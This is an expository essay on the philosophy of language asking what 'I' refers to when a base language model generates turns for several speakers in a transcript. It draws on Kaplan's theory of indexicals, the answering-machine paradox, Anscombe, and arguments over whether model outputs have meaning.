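# What "I" refers to when a base language model continues a transcript with several speakers

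## How a base model writes "I" for several speakers

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. A base model is a language model trained on a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Given the start of an interview, a play script or a forum thread, it continues the text, usually with turns by more than one speaker, most of whom eventually say "I". When a person says "I", the word ordinarily refers to that person, a rule that philosophers of language have worked out in some detail. But when a base model produces "I" in a turn by an invented caller to a radio programme, nobody has spoken, and it is not obvious what, if anything, the word refers to.

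### From next-token prediction to a transcript

Base models are made by pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as repeatedly predicting the next word across an enormous corpus. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the network takes in everything up to that point (the prefix) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which uses a toy vocabulary of four words, the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

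The corpus already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything. The training program takes the probability that the network gave to that token and computes its negative logarithm, the loss. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The program's only objective is to lower the average loss, which it does by adjusting the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. The corpus includes interviews, screenplays and forum arguments, so lowering the loss also means predicting a plausible reply after a question and an "I" where a person would have written "I". The loss is computed the same way for every token, whether it is a pronoun in one speaker's turn or a comma.

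Pretraining produces a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write it as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. To generate text, a second, much simpler program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prefix, and runs the network again on the longer prefix. In the textbook example, the draw might yield "all", after which "the" is the most likely next token, with probability 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of a document or reaches a length limit.

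The network's input is a single string, with no mark to distinguish tokens that a person typed from tokens that the loop added. If the loop has just produced a speaker's name and a colon, everything after that, including any "I", depends on the name exactly as if a person had typed it.

### The phone-in

A base model might be given the transcript of a radio phone-in about a flood, with the speaker labels HOST, DANA and MIKE, each followed by a colon. Dana has already said that she left home at midnight, and Mike has said that he would not leave. The prefix ends with the host asking what they did when the water came up. Next comes a label, then the first word of a turn.

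The numbers here are made up for illustration. After the host's question, the model gives "DANA:" a probability of 0.6, "MIKE:" 0.3, and "HOST:" 0.1, since hosts sometimes keep talking. Once the label is written, the probabilities for the first word of the turn depend on the speaker, because Mike has been starting his turns with "I" more often than Dana has.

| Next label | P(label) | P("I" first, given the label) | P(label, then "I") |
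|---|---|---|---|
| DANA: | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| MIKE: | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| HOST: | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. (A label usually takes up several tokens, so P(label) is itself a product of token probabilities, but this doesn't affect the result.) In a hundred runs of the loop from the same prefix, about fifteen continuations would open with an "I" in Dana's turn and about twelve with an "I" in Mike's.

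The same network with the same weights writes both pronouns. Only the preceding text differs, with the label "DANA:" before one "I" and "MIKE:" before the other. A different prefix produces different activity inside the network, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt doesn't change the weights. Both pronouns can also appear in a single continuation. Dana can finish her turn, the label "MIKE:" can follow, and the network can generate a second "I" a few tokens after the first.

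*Multi-Party Chat* (2023) describes a model trained to generate the next speaker's name and then the utterance, as in "King: I am blessing you with my visit", for all the characters in a conversation. A base model does not get this special training on group dialogue, but one that has seen enough transcripts also generates the name before the utterance, because that is the order in labelled transcripts.

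Settings outside the network also affect whose "I" appears. One such setting is temperature, the number by which the sampling program divides the scores before it turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. If we treat each label as one token, Dana's 0.6 becomes 0.78, Mike's 0.3 becomes 0.20 and the host's share drops to 0.02. At a temperature close to zero, the program picks Dana to answer first every time.

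### Where the label does not settle it

The phone-in is a tidy case, with a name in front of every turn. Much of the text on the web is less helpful.

Suppose the transcriber left the names out and marked each new turn with a dash. The model now has to put a first word after the dash without any label to go on. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a formula for this situation. They write the probability of an utterance u in a context c as an average over possible speakers z:

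p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The integral averages the probability of the utterance over the possible speakers, weighting each speaker by the probability that they have the turn. With the phone-in numbers, it becomes a sum of three terms, and the probability that the turn opens with "I" is 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.28. Given that "I", the probability that Dana is speaking is 0.15/0.28, or about 54 percent, and the probability that Mike is speaking is about 43 percent. If the next word is "stayed", and its probability after "I" is 0.3 for Mike and 0.02 for each of the others, the probability that Mike is speaking rises to about 92 percent. The model can therefore write "I" before the text makes clear which speaker it refers to.

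The formula describes the distribution of human utterances. Kang and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model's distribution towards this one, at least in the ideal case of representative data and complete training. The formula correctly implies that many speakers remain possible when the context gives little information, but it is not evidence that the network first picks a speaker and then writes.

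Forum threads cause a different problem, because the nearest label can be the wrong one. Suppose Mike posts on the programme's forum, copies Dana's sentence "I left at midnight" to the top of his post, and adds underneath, "I stayed." Both pronouns then appear under his user name, "MIKE". Readers can tell that the first "I" is Dana's from an indent, a box or a ">" at the start of the line, but these marks can disappear when a program strips a web page down to plain text for training. Nested quotations, with Mike quoting Dana quoting the host, make the problem worse.

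A label can also name a real person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can only continue speeches by Barack Obama if it has some model of Barack Obama. The "I" in such a continuation appears under the name of a real man who never said the sentence. Dana may not exist outside the text. Somebody may have made her up for the prefix, but an identical prefix could come from the records of an actual broadcast, and then the continuation would put new words under the name of a woman who did call in.

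The label may also name an AI. Ross, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*, built a programming helper on Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with further training on program code but not as a chat assistant. Their prefix introduced a character named Socrates, "an expert automatic AI software engineering assistant", and gave a few sample exchanges between Socrates and a user. When asked where exactly it was, Socrates answered that it was an AI program and probably existed as a process on a set of servers. Ross and colleagues trace such machine-like answers to the wording of the prefix, though they sound like the system describing itself, and suspect that another persona would have given very different ones. In the same conversation, Socrates says "I can't speak German" but replies in German when the user switches to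 it.

The AI named in a speaker label need not be the AI that generates the text. *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes conversations that the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 wrote between a human and "GPT-5", "Claude-5" or "Grok-5". DeepSeek generated every "I" under the label "GPT-5". In some of these conversations, the "human" also sounded like a language model. Base models may seldom write as an AI unless prompted to. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found almost no first-person claims to be an AI in the output of Pythia-410M, a small base model.

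### The turns of the person at the keyboard

Suppose the person who typed the phone-in prefix thinks of herself as the host. She wrote the host's question and is waiting for a caller to answer. The loop writes Dana's answer and continues, because in a transcript the host usually speaks again after a caller answers. It writes "HOST:" and something like "I want to bring Mike in here," using "I" in a turn she had thought of as hers.

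In a conversation with a base model, something outside the model has to stop it from writing the user's turns. The program that Ross and colleagues wrote added the user's message to the transcript, put "Socrates:" after it, and called the model with a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends generation. They explain that without one, the model would have gone on to write the user's expected reply as well. The model appears to wait for the user's answer because the program cuts off the transcript before that reply. *Multi-Party Chat* uses a similar rule, under which the system outputs nothing if the predicted next speaker is a human participant.

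Developers make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by training a base model further on selected dialogues and on people's preferences between answers, a stage called post-training. The resulting model writes by default as one character, the assistant in a conversation with a user, whereas a base model writes as whichever speaker the text makes likely.

Base and post-trained models also differ when they write the human side of a conversation. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on human turns from Reddit threads, chat logs and task-oriented dialogues. The base models gave the real human text about the same probability as their own samples. The post-trained versions gave very high probability to their own output and much less to the human text. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had eleven post-trained models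 generate text under the user's label after an assistant's answer. When the most probable token was chosen at every step, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never produced a real follow-up to the answer on a set of school mathematics problems. Typical failures were repeating the original question or continuing in the assistant's voice. Random sampling at temperature 1 raised the follow-up rate of one of the larger Qwen models from 0 to 22 percent, so that model had not lost the ability. Because all eleven models were post-trained, this experiment alone cannot show that post-training causes the failures.

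### Three candidate answers

In the earlier continuation, Dana's turn begins "I left at midnight" and Mike's begins "I stayed". There are three possible answers to what the two pronouns refer to.

One answer is that "I" refers to the character who is speaking. Dana's "I" refers to Dana and Mike's to Mike, even though one network wrote both. This is how people read novels and plays. Marks and colleagues treat the characters in a model's text as a different type of entity from the model, and think it makes sense to discuss a character's beliefs and goals even where it would be doubtful to say the network has any. People who accept this answer can still disagree about what a character is, including whether the model simulates speakers or only predicts a document in which they appear.

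Another answer is that the pronoun refers to nothing. The sentence is grammatical and readers understand it, but "I" picks out no one, in Dana's turn or in Mike's. This claim is stronger than the remark by Shanahan and colleagues that there is "no-one at home" when a dialogue system talks of its own survival. They mean that no conscious entity with its own agenda is behind the words, and someone could agree with that and still hold that "I" refers to a fictional caller.

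The remaining candidate is the generator, the system that produces the text. If "I" refers to the generator, Dana's "I" and Mike's "I" refer to the same thing despite their different labels. That thing still has to be specified. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues received a reply from ChatGPT, a post-trained assistant, that its "I" could refer either to the specific instance in the conversation or to ChatGPT as a whole. For a base model, the generator could be either the trained weights, which are the same for every text the model continues, or the network as run on one particular prefix. "Generator" here means the latter, so the phone-in has one generator and three speakers.

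## What theories of the pronoun imply for generated transcripts

The standard theory of "I" starts from people talking face to face. Philosophers have already had to amend it for answering machines, postcards and notes on doors, where the speaker is absent when the message is heard or read. Generated transcripts differ from these cases because nobody ever said the words.

### Kaplan's rule

David Kaplan's account of "I" distinguishes two things that could each be called the word's meaning. The first is its character, a rule that takes a context and returns a person, and that stays the same whoever uses the word. "Character" here is a technical term, unrelated to characters in a play. The second is its content, which is what the word contributes to a particular statement. When Dana says "I left at midnight", the content of "I" is Dana herself. When Mike says the same words, the rule is the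 same but the content is Mike, so he makes a different claim.

A context, in this theory, is a list of four items: an agent a, a place l, a time t and a possible world w, which is a complete way things could be. The rule for "here" returns the place, the rule for "now" returns the time, and the rule for "I" returns the agent:

⟨a, l, t, w⟩ → a

Informally, the agent is the speaker or writer. Michaelson stresses in *Shifty Characters* that the speaker's intentions don't affect what "I" refers to. If Dana thinks she is Mike and means to talk about Mike, her "I" still refers to Dana. By contrast, what "this" and "that" refer to is usually thought to depend partly on what the speaker has in mind.

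The content of "I" is the person speaking, not the description "the speaker". Huang (2025), in *Non-referential Uses of "I" and Its Perspectival Character*, sets out Kaplan's argument for this. "I may not be speaking" can be true, because Dana might have kept quiet that night, but "The speaker may not be speaking" cannot be true if it means that whoever is speaking in some possible situation is not speaking there. So the role of speaker only identifies Dana, and the statement is then about her. This is a problem if Dana is invented, because the theory requires a person as the content of "I" and there isn't one.

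Kaplan was especially interested in "I am here now", which he calls "deeply, and in some sense universally, true" in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, since anyone who understands it knows that nobody can utter it falsely. What it states could still have been false, because Dana, who is at her brother's house, might have been on the road. Kaplan gets both results by admitting only proper contexts, in which the agent is at the place of the context at its time and in its world. "I am here now" is true in every proper context.

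### When the speaker is elsewhere

Suppose someone calls Dana's house while she is out, and a machine plays "I am not here now" in her voice. Most people would call the message true, but Kaplan's theory makes it false. Sidelle named this the answering machine paradox in 1991, and philosophers who have proposed repairs disagree about which part of the theory to abandon.

*Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, by Briciu, defends and extends Sidelle's own solution, which drops the requirement that the agent be present. A machine lets a person speak at a distance. When Dana records the message, she produces only a token, a physical instance of the words. The utterance is an intentional act that takes place later, each time the machine plays the token to a caller as she planned. Briciu compares this with a stop sign, where the traffic officer who holds up the sign is telling people to stop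 and the person who painted it isn't. If the wind takes a note off an office door and somebody finds it miles away years later, no utterance takes place there, because the writer never meant to speak about that place. Briciu identifies the agent as the person responsible for the speech act, a criterion borrowed from Ciecierski and Rudnicki.

Predelli keeps the rule for "I" but lets the speaker's intention choose the context in which it is applied. Dana intends "now" to pick out the time of each playing and "I" to pick out herself. Michaelson objects that this makes the context far too easy to shift. He imagines that his office-mate is ill and her students are waiting outside. He opens the door and shouts "I am not here now", intending her to be the agent. On Predelli's theory he has said something true about her, although the students are unlikely to understand it that way. Predelli can answer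 that what a sentence communicates is a poor guide to what it means. Michaelson replies that the answering machine would then give no reason to revise Kaplan's theory, since the only evidence against it was what the message communicates.

Michaelson's own repair leaves out intentions and ties the agent to the kind of channel. The agent is the speaker in face-to-face conversation, the owner of the line on an answering machine (though he admits "owner" may not be quite the right word), and the author on a postcard. Such conventions form because people have to coordinate repeatedly, and anyone who ignores an established pattern risks being misunderstood. In a video will, "today" can mean the day of the recording ("Today I met with my lawyer") or the day the heirs watch it ("Today you all received a phone call"). Michaelson concludes that video wills have no settled convention yet. Briciu uses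 almost the same pair of sentences to argue that the referent depends on when the speaker meant to be speaking, and never on the device.

All three repairs assume that a person chose the words. A fourth, by Cohen, also assumes this. On his account, "I" depends on the occasion when someone first uttered or wrote the sentence, while "here" and "now" depend on the occasion when it is played.

### Speaking in someone else's voice

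People also say "I" without talking about themselves. The host of the phone-in might say, "You look at the water and think, I'll be fine." She isn't claiming that she will be fine. Huang calls such cases simulated uses. One example comes from an article on online shopping, where the writer presents a shopper's thought, "I want that!", followed by a click. Another passage is written in the voice of an employee who feels that his boss has mistreated him and wants to get even. No particular shopper or employee has to exist.

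According to Huang, the identity of the person voiced consists of the properties that the sentence and its surroundings give them. If the writer learns that somebody's boss has mistreated him, she cannot then wonder whether he is the employee she is simulating, because there is nothing more to that employee than the description. Huang therefore denies that "I" is directly referential in such uses, so these uses count against Kaplan's claim that only quotation can shift the word.

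Huang gives two reasons against equating simulation with quotation, as a defender of Kaplan might do. A report that Bush said the enemy "misunderestimated me" is false unless Bush used those words, and its "me" gets its referent from the occasion on which he spoke. A simulated thought doesn't require exact words or an original occasion.

In the transcript of a real broadcast, much as in a long quotation, what each "I" refers to depends on the moment when the caller spoke. A generated turn has no such moment, and in that respect it is more like Huang's shopper than a quotation. But the writer on shopping decides to put herself in the shopper's place, whereas nobody makes that decision when the sampling loop generates a turn for Dana.

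### "I was born in Ohio" in four turns

Suppose a base model writes "I was born in Ohio" in four texts. In the phone-in, the speaker is Dana, a person invented for the prefix. In an interview, the sentence follows the label BARACK OBAMA, though the real Obama was born in Hawaii. In a forum thread, it appears under the user name "riverrat88", and all we can learn about this user from the thread is that they live near water. In the last text, the label is DEEPSEEK V3.1, and the model writing the text is the base version of DeepSeek V3.1.

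Kaplan, Predelli, Michaelson and Briciu built their theories for human speakers, so applying them to generated transcripts is an extrapolation. Applying Predelli's rule also requires assuming an intention, which can only come from the person who wrote the prefix. Applying Michaelson's requires assuming a convention for transcripts, most obviously that the agent is the speaker whom the label names.

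| What fixes the referent | DANA | BARACK OBAMA | riverrat88 | DEEPSEEK V3.1 | "I was born in Ohio" is true if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker present when the words occur (Kaplan) | no one | no one | no one | no one | a speaker is present and was born in Ohio |
| Person responsible for an utterance at a distance | no one | no one | no one | no one | someone makes the words their own act and was born in Ohio |
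| Context intended by the writer of the prefix (Predelli) | Dana | Obama | the poster she had in mind, if any | the model | the one she had in mind was born in Ohio |
| Convention for transcripts: the labelled speaker | Dana | Obama | the poster in this thread | whatever "DeepSeek V3.1" names | the labelled speaker was born in Ohio |
| Description in the text (simulated use) | the caller described | Obama as portrayed | the poster described | an AI as described | the description includes an Ohio birth |
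| Production of the token | the generator | the generator | the generator | the generator | the generator was born in Ohio |

The entries for Kaplan assume that the generator is not a speaker. If it were one, his rule would give the same answers as the producer rule.

Even the rules that give Dana's "I" a referent have trouble with whether what she says is true. Ciecierski (2022), in *A Note on the Demonstrative Uses of Indexicals*, leaves open whether words used of imaginary things refer to nothing or to fictional characters, understood as abstract objects. Neither option gives Dana an actual birthplace. Her sentence about where she was born can still be true in the story, and generating it helps make it true there, provided that nothing earlier in the transcript has put her birth somewhere else.

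Obama's case is easier to judge. Readers who know where he was born will call the sentence false without asking what wrote it. The convention for transcripts gives that result. The simulated-use rule may not, because if the text alone determines who is being portrayed, a sentence about an Ohio birth becomes part of the portrayal. The transcript can also be wrong about what was said. If the model had written "I was born in Hawaii", the statement would be true of Obama, but a text presented as the record of an interview would still be false because he never said it there.

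The theory that "I" refers to whoever is responsible for the utterance gives a stranger answer if a forger publishes the generated interview as genuine. In Briciu's example, Ben pins a note reading "I am not here today" to the door of his absent colleague Joe, and the students who read it take "I" to be Joe, as Ben hoped. Briciu says that "I" refers to Ben, because he is responsible for the note, and that the students misread it to his advantage. By the same reasoning, the "I" in the forged interview refers to the forger, and "I was born in Ohio" is true if she was born there.

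Głowacki (2021), in *On Production and Use of Tokens of "I"*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a very similar prank. Alice puts a sticker reading "Don't blame me: I voted for Trump" on the door of her neighbour Bob, a loyal Democrat. Głowacki holds that "I" refers to Bob, who neither made the sticker nor put it up. The Obama case depends largely on this disagreement. If Głowacki is right, the "I" in a text can refer to a living man who had no part in the text, whereas on Briciu's view the text can only make readers think it does. The forged interview seems to me to fit Głowacki's view better, because hardly anyone would check the forger's birthplace to find out whether the sentence is true.

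The two views give the same referent when the person named accepts the words. Briciu agrees that when a king sends a sentry to say "I surrender", the king is the one surrendering. If Obama read a generated speech, approved it and had an aide deliver it, the "I" would refer to him on Briciu's account too.

In the forum example, "whoever the label names" has to mean the participant in this thread. A real stranger may use the name "riverrat88" on another site, but the sentence is surely not about them. If the participant in this thread doesn't exist outside the text, the closest comparison is Ciecierski's note "I am not in the office" pinned to the door of a room that nobody has ever used. Readers can tell from the door where to look for the referent of "I", but the room has no occupant.

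With the label DEEPSEEK V3.1, the producer rule and the label rule nearly agree, but the label rule selects the model in general and the producer rule selects one run of it. Neither the model nor the run was born, though someone might stretch the word to cover training in an Ohio data centre. The rules nearly agree only because of the label. DeepSeek's base model has also written turns for "GPT-5", where the label rule selects GPT-5 and the producer rule still selects the run of DeepSeek's model.

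### The rule that "I" refers to its producer

Głowacki quotes a version of the producer rule from the philosopher John Campbell: "Any token of 'I' refers to whoever produced it". The rule is attractive for generated text because it does not depend on anyone's intentions or on a label that may be missing, and something must have produced even an unlabelled "I".

Cargile (2019), in *The First Person*, defends the rule as a rule of thumb for people learning English. He imagines a man named Mog hiding from someone trying to serve him a subpoena. Mog can open the door and say "Mog is not here" with some hope of success, but if he says "I am not here", he gives himself away, because everybody knows the rule and applies it to the man in the doorway. Cargile claims only that a simple rule that works in common cases is more useful than one hedged against every exception.

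The phone-in is one of the cases where it breaks down. Suppose the loop writes "I left at midnight" for Dana and then "I didn't leave" for Mike. Let g be the generator. Under the producer rule, the two turns state:

Dana: g left.

Mike: g did not leave.

Under this rule, both callers use "I" to refer to the network, so they contradict each other, although any listener would hear two people describing different nights. Mike's sentence is true and Dana's is false, whatever happened in the story, because a network has no house to leave. The rule also implies that a playwright who writes both parts contradicts herself, and nobody reads plays that way.

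The rule also makes Dana's "I" change its referent partway through the transcript, at a point the text doesn't mark. Someone typed her earlier remark about leaving home as part of the prefix, so that "I" would refer to the typist. Her next "I" comes from the loop and would refer to the generator.

A defender could treat each run of the network as a separate producer. Each token takes its own run, so Dana and Mike would no longer share a producer. But then the two uses of "I" in "I left at midnight and I never went back" refer to different producers, and it no longer follows that anyone both left and never went back. Counting one producer per turn avoids this problem, but turns begin and end at the speaker labels, so the labels would then fix the reference after all.

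The rule also has problems when applied to people. Głowacki describes someone who speaks in court for a mute defendant and says "I admit to committing this crime". The speaker says the word "I", but the defendant is the one who confesses. Similarly, workers who print "I voted for Trump" stickers aren't telling anyone how they voted.

It's also unclear whether a base model is a producer in the required sense. Głowacki treats production as an intentional action in which the producer sets out to make a physical inscription or sound. Cargile describes words that fall off a pile and happen to form the sentence "I recommend that you sell your stock". That "I" has no user, and it has no producer unless gravity and wind count. A base model's output is much less accidental, since training made "I" likely where a person would write it. But if production requires an intention to make the token, that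 regularity isn't enough, and under the rule "I" refers to nobody. If production only means causing the token, "I" refers to the generator, and the contradictions follow.

### The rule that the label supplies the agent

Under the label rule, the agent of each turn is the speaker named in the label. Dana's "I" then refers to Dana in both the typed and generated parts, and Mike doesn't contradict her. The rule needs a new context for every turn, because Michaelson holds that repeated uses of "I" in a single context always refer to the same thing. The linguist Craige Roberts offers a way to get one. In her account, part of an utterance can have its own local context, where a word like "I" depends on the perspective of the agent under consideration. Roberts is not writing about speaker labels, but readers can tell from a label whose perspective comes next.

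A speaker's label doesn't always show who "I" refers to, since speakers sometimes express other people's words or thoughts. When the host says "You look at the water and think, I'll be fine", the label HOST gives the wrong person for "I". So does the label MIKE above a sentence that Mike has copied from Dana's post. It's better to treat the label as a default that a quotation or a simulated thought can override. If a dash replaces the name, there is no default.

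A harder objection is that when a model generates the label "DANA:", nobody means Dana to be the agent of the context. The label comes from a random draw, whereas a typist transcribing a real conversation writes it because Dana spoke.

The writer of the prefix, the obvious person to appeal to, could intend in advance that every "I" after "DANA:" belongs to Dana, but she doesn't know what Dana will say. The owner of an answering machine likewise intends her message for callers she cannot foresee, though she knows what it says. Her not knowing what Dana will say is enough to rule out an utterance in Briciu's sense, which requires a person to set up a device so that it produces a sentence with a particular content at an intended time and place. Even Briciu's station master, who sleeps while her loudspeakers announce the trains, recorded the announcements herself.

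A blanket intention also covers only a limited range of cases. The loop may introduce a new caller, "RAY:", whom the writer of the prefix never thought of, or a program may feed in prefixes that no person reads. Ciecierski's account has a similar limit. He treats a note pinned to a door as something like pointing, and a label could work the same way. But he defines pointing as an intentional action, so his account could cover only the labels that somebody typed.

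*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the designers' intentions can give ChatGPT's output meaning and truth-value. For a base model, the relevant intention was to lower the average loss on a corpus, which has little to do with making Dana the subject of a sentence. Developers have made more specific choices for trained assistants. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) studies models that receive each conversation in a fixed chat template. All the messages have the same token form, and only the role header, which the template assigns in advance, shows which of them are the model's own. The phone-in transcript that a base model continues has no such header, since "DANA:" is no more the model's own label than "MIKE:" is.

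I think the best defence of the label rule is that nobody has to intend each context. Under Michaelson's conventions, a caller who hears "I am not here now" on an answering machine does not need to work out what the owner had in mind. A convention can also attach a result to a random event. Nobody intends a particular person to win a raffle, but the rules make whoever is drawn the winner. Readers of interviews and plays already take "I" to refer to whoever is named before the colon, so a random draw that yields "MIKE:" makes Mike the agent under that convention.

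Michaelson might not accept this use of his theory. He leaves pretence to pragmatics, the study of how people use sentences on particular occasions, because the cues for pretence are too varied to support one convention. A speaker may put on a costume, change her tone of voice or simply have set the scene a few sentences earlier. Labels are far more uniform, which makes them a plausible basis for a convention. It is less certain that the convention already covers generated text. Readers learned it from transcripts whose speakers had spoken and from plays whose authors had chosen every line. They take a name like Obama's to mean the man when they read an interview, but may take it to mean only the part when they read a play.

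Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, doubt that there is a suitable agent under either rule. They argue that neither a language model nor the characters it voices seem to occupy the kind of space in which "I" or "here" could pick out an appropriate referent. If a referent has to be something in the actual world, the objection is strong against an invented caller such as Dana. She is at her brother's house in the story but has no location outside it, and the convention cannot supply a person for her label to identify. The objection is weaker against the turn labelled BARACK OBAMA, because he has a location and the convention requires only that the label lead readers to him.

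## The case that the "I" refers to nothing

If Dana has no existence outside the transcript, the simplest conclusion is that her "I" refers to nothing. Three arguments lead to that conclusion, and small changes to the phone-in show how they differ. If a novelist writes Dana's turn, the novelist means something by every word, but Dana still doesn't exist. If the base model writes a turn for a real caller, "I" has someone to refer to, but nobody meant anything by the sentence. Even if the real caller says "I left at midnight" on air and means it, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe would have denied that her "I" refers to anyone.

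### An invented caller

The most familiar argument draws on fiction. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) applies Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which he developed for novels, plays and children's games, to generated text. In Walton's theory, something is fictional if the players of a game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it. A prop is an object, such as a doll or the text of a story, that determines what they should imagine. On this view, being fictional is not a way of being true, so it can be fictional that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street even if there is no Holmes and no other world where he lived there.

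On this theory, a reader of the phone-in should imagine that a woman called Dana is telling the host about her own night. In that imagined conversation, "I" refers to Dana, but in reality it refers to nothing, unless fictional characters are abstract objects and "I" refers to one of those.

Something can be a prop even if nobody intended it to tell a story. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a tale about three bears, and thinks people could enjoy it much as they enjoy any other story. The output of a sampling loop can therefore serve as a prop too.

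Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. When ELIZA prints a question, the user should imagine that DOCTOR has asked it. Mallory compares the program to a doll, which represents itself as a baby. The phone-in is more like a printed play, because nothing in it invites the reader to imagine that the network is Dana.

This argument that "I" refers to nothing depends entirely on Dana being invented. The pronoun keeps its ordinary meaning, and readers know which woman to imagine. Mallory also holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but that is a separate claim, because a novel's sentences about invented people are meaningful.

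### Anscombe's thesis

Anscombe claimed in her paper "The First Person" that nobody's "I" refers to anything. Noonan, in *The First Person and "The First Person"*, explains this by quoting a comparison from Peter van Inwagen. "The present King of France" is a phrase for picking someone out, and it fails because France has no king. "If" and "however" aren't used to pick anyone out, so they can't fail in this way, and Anscombe thought the same was true of "I".

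Anscombe argued by elimination. To use a name, she assumed, people must know what sort of thing it names and have some way of identifying it. To use "this", they must be able to answer "this what?" She then imagined floating in a tank of tepid water, anaesthetised and unable to see, speak or touch anything. She could still think "I won't let this happen again!", although she could no longer sense her body. If "I" had to pick out something present to her, the only candidate left was the thinking itself, a Cartesian ego that might last no longer than the thought. She found this intolerable and concluded that "I" does not refer.

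Noonan thinks the tank shows that "I" doesn't work like "this". But Anscombe's list leaves out words such as "here" and "now". Someone in the tank can think "here" without any information about where the tank is, and "I" could work the same way.

Anscombe had an argument that would exclude this option too. The obvious rule is that "I" is the word each person uses to speak of himself. If "himself" means what he would express by saying "I", the rule is circular. If it is the ordinary reflexive, as in "Cato killed himself", the rule leaves out something important, because John Smith might read aloud from a will about John Horatio Auberon Smith and speak of himself without knowing it. Noonan answers by stating the rule without a reflexive: for any person x, when x uses "I", x refers to x. No other pronoun, and no name or description, follows that rule.

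Noonan concedes part of her case, because he thinks the rule can't guarantee a referent. Suppose surgeons are going to divide a man's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies. On one description, two people, Lefty and Righty, have shared the original body all along. When they say "I am hungry" before the operation, neither can single himself out, and Noonan thinks the word may then fail to refer. He claims only that nothing shows this description to be wrong.

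If Anscombe is right, "I" in a recording of a real broadcast refers to nothing either, so her thesis gives no reason to treat generated transcripts differently. If Noonan is right, "I" can refer, but his rule applies only when someone uses the word. Whether anyone uses the "I" in Dana's generated turn depends on how the text was produced.

### The no-meaning argument

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

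1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot have attitudes of the right kind.

It follows that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. The "I" in Dana's turn would then refer to nothing, but only because no word in the turn, including "left" and "midnight", would have a literal meaning.

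They support the first premise with a series of cases. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. They think most people would call her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the baseball bat. What she said must therefore depend on what she had in mind. Pronouns such as "she" raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either.

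These cases don't directly affect "I", since on the standard theory the speaker's intentions don't determine its referent, but a more general part of the argument applies to it. Marks on a page have no meaning of their own, and infinitely many possible languages would give them different meanings, so something has to connect a mark to the conventions of a particular language. Hattangadi and Schoubye think this requires a speaker who has beliefs about what words mean and intends to express something with them. These beliefs and intentions can be implicit. Sita doesn't need to think about conventions when she says "bat", as long as her concept of the animal explains why she said it.

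They base the second premise on how the models work. The program that cuts text into tokens selects frequent strings of characters, which often aren't units of meaning. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers shows which it is processing. If a model intends anything, they argue, it intends to predict the next token. Random sampling sharpens the contrast with Sita, who may hesitate between several ways of putting one thought. The tokens available to the sampling program need not express the same thought, so Dana might leave at midnight in one run of the phone-in and stay in another.

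Readers still understand such text and learn from it. Hattangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. Someone who finds an English sentence in an ant's trail can pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattangadi and Schoubye think readers do the same with a model's output.

Hattangadi and Schoubye oversimplify the networks when they claim that "bat" receives the same vector whether it means the animal or the baseball bat. The token does enter the network with the same vector in both cases, but a transformer, the usual design for language models, then computes a new vector for each occurrence from the surrounding words, so the two meanings can get different vectors. They could still reply that these vectors also need an interpretation.

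The conclusion is also strange when applied to a transcript. A person typed the first half of Dana's interview, so that half could be English, while the continuation would only look like English. The change could come mid-sentence, and no reader could find it.

### Meaning without the model's intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the premise about intentions for people as well as machines. In one of their examples, a doctor looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should receive hers at six o'clock. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions if she gives Jane the medication two hours later. His words have a public meaning that differs from what he has in mind.

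They make a similar point about slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say "racket" and says "bat" has still produced the word "bat". On their account, which word a person has produced depends on which item their language system selected from their mental lexicon, and on the history that connects that item to the word's coining. This can also explain Sita's mistake, because she selected the word for the animal and so her statement was false. Her case therefore doesn't show that intentions, rather than the process of selecting words, determine what someone has said.

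On this view, a model's output can be meaningful even if no mind produced it, as long as it contains conventional forms with the right histories and connects them as ordinary discourse does.

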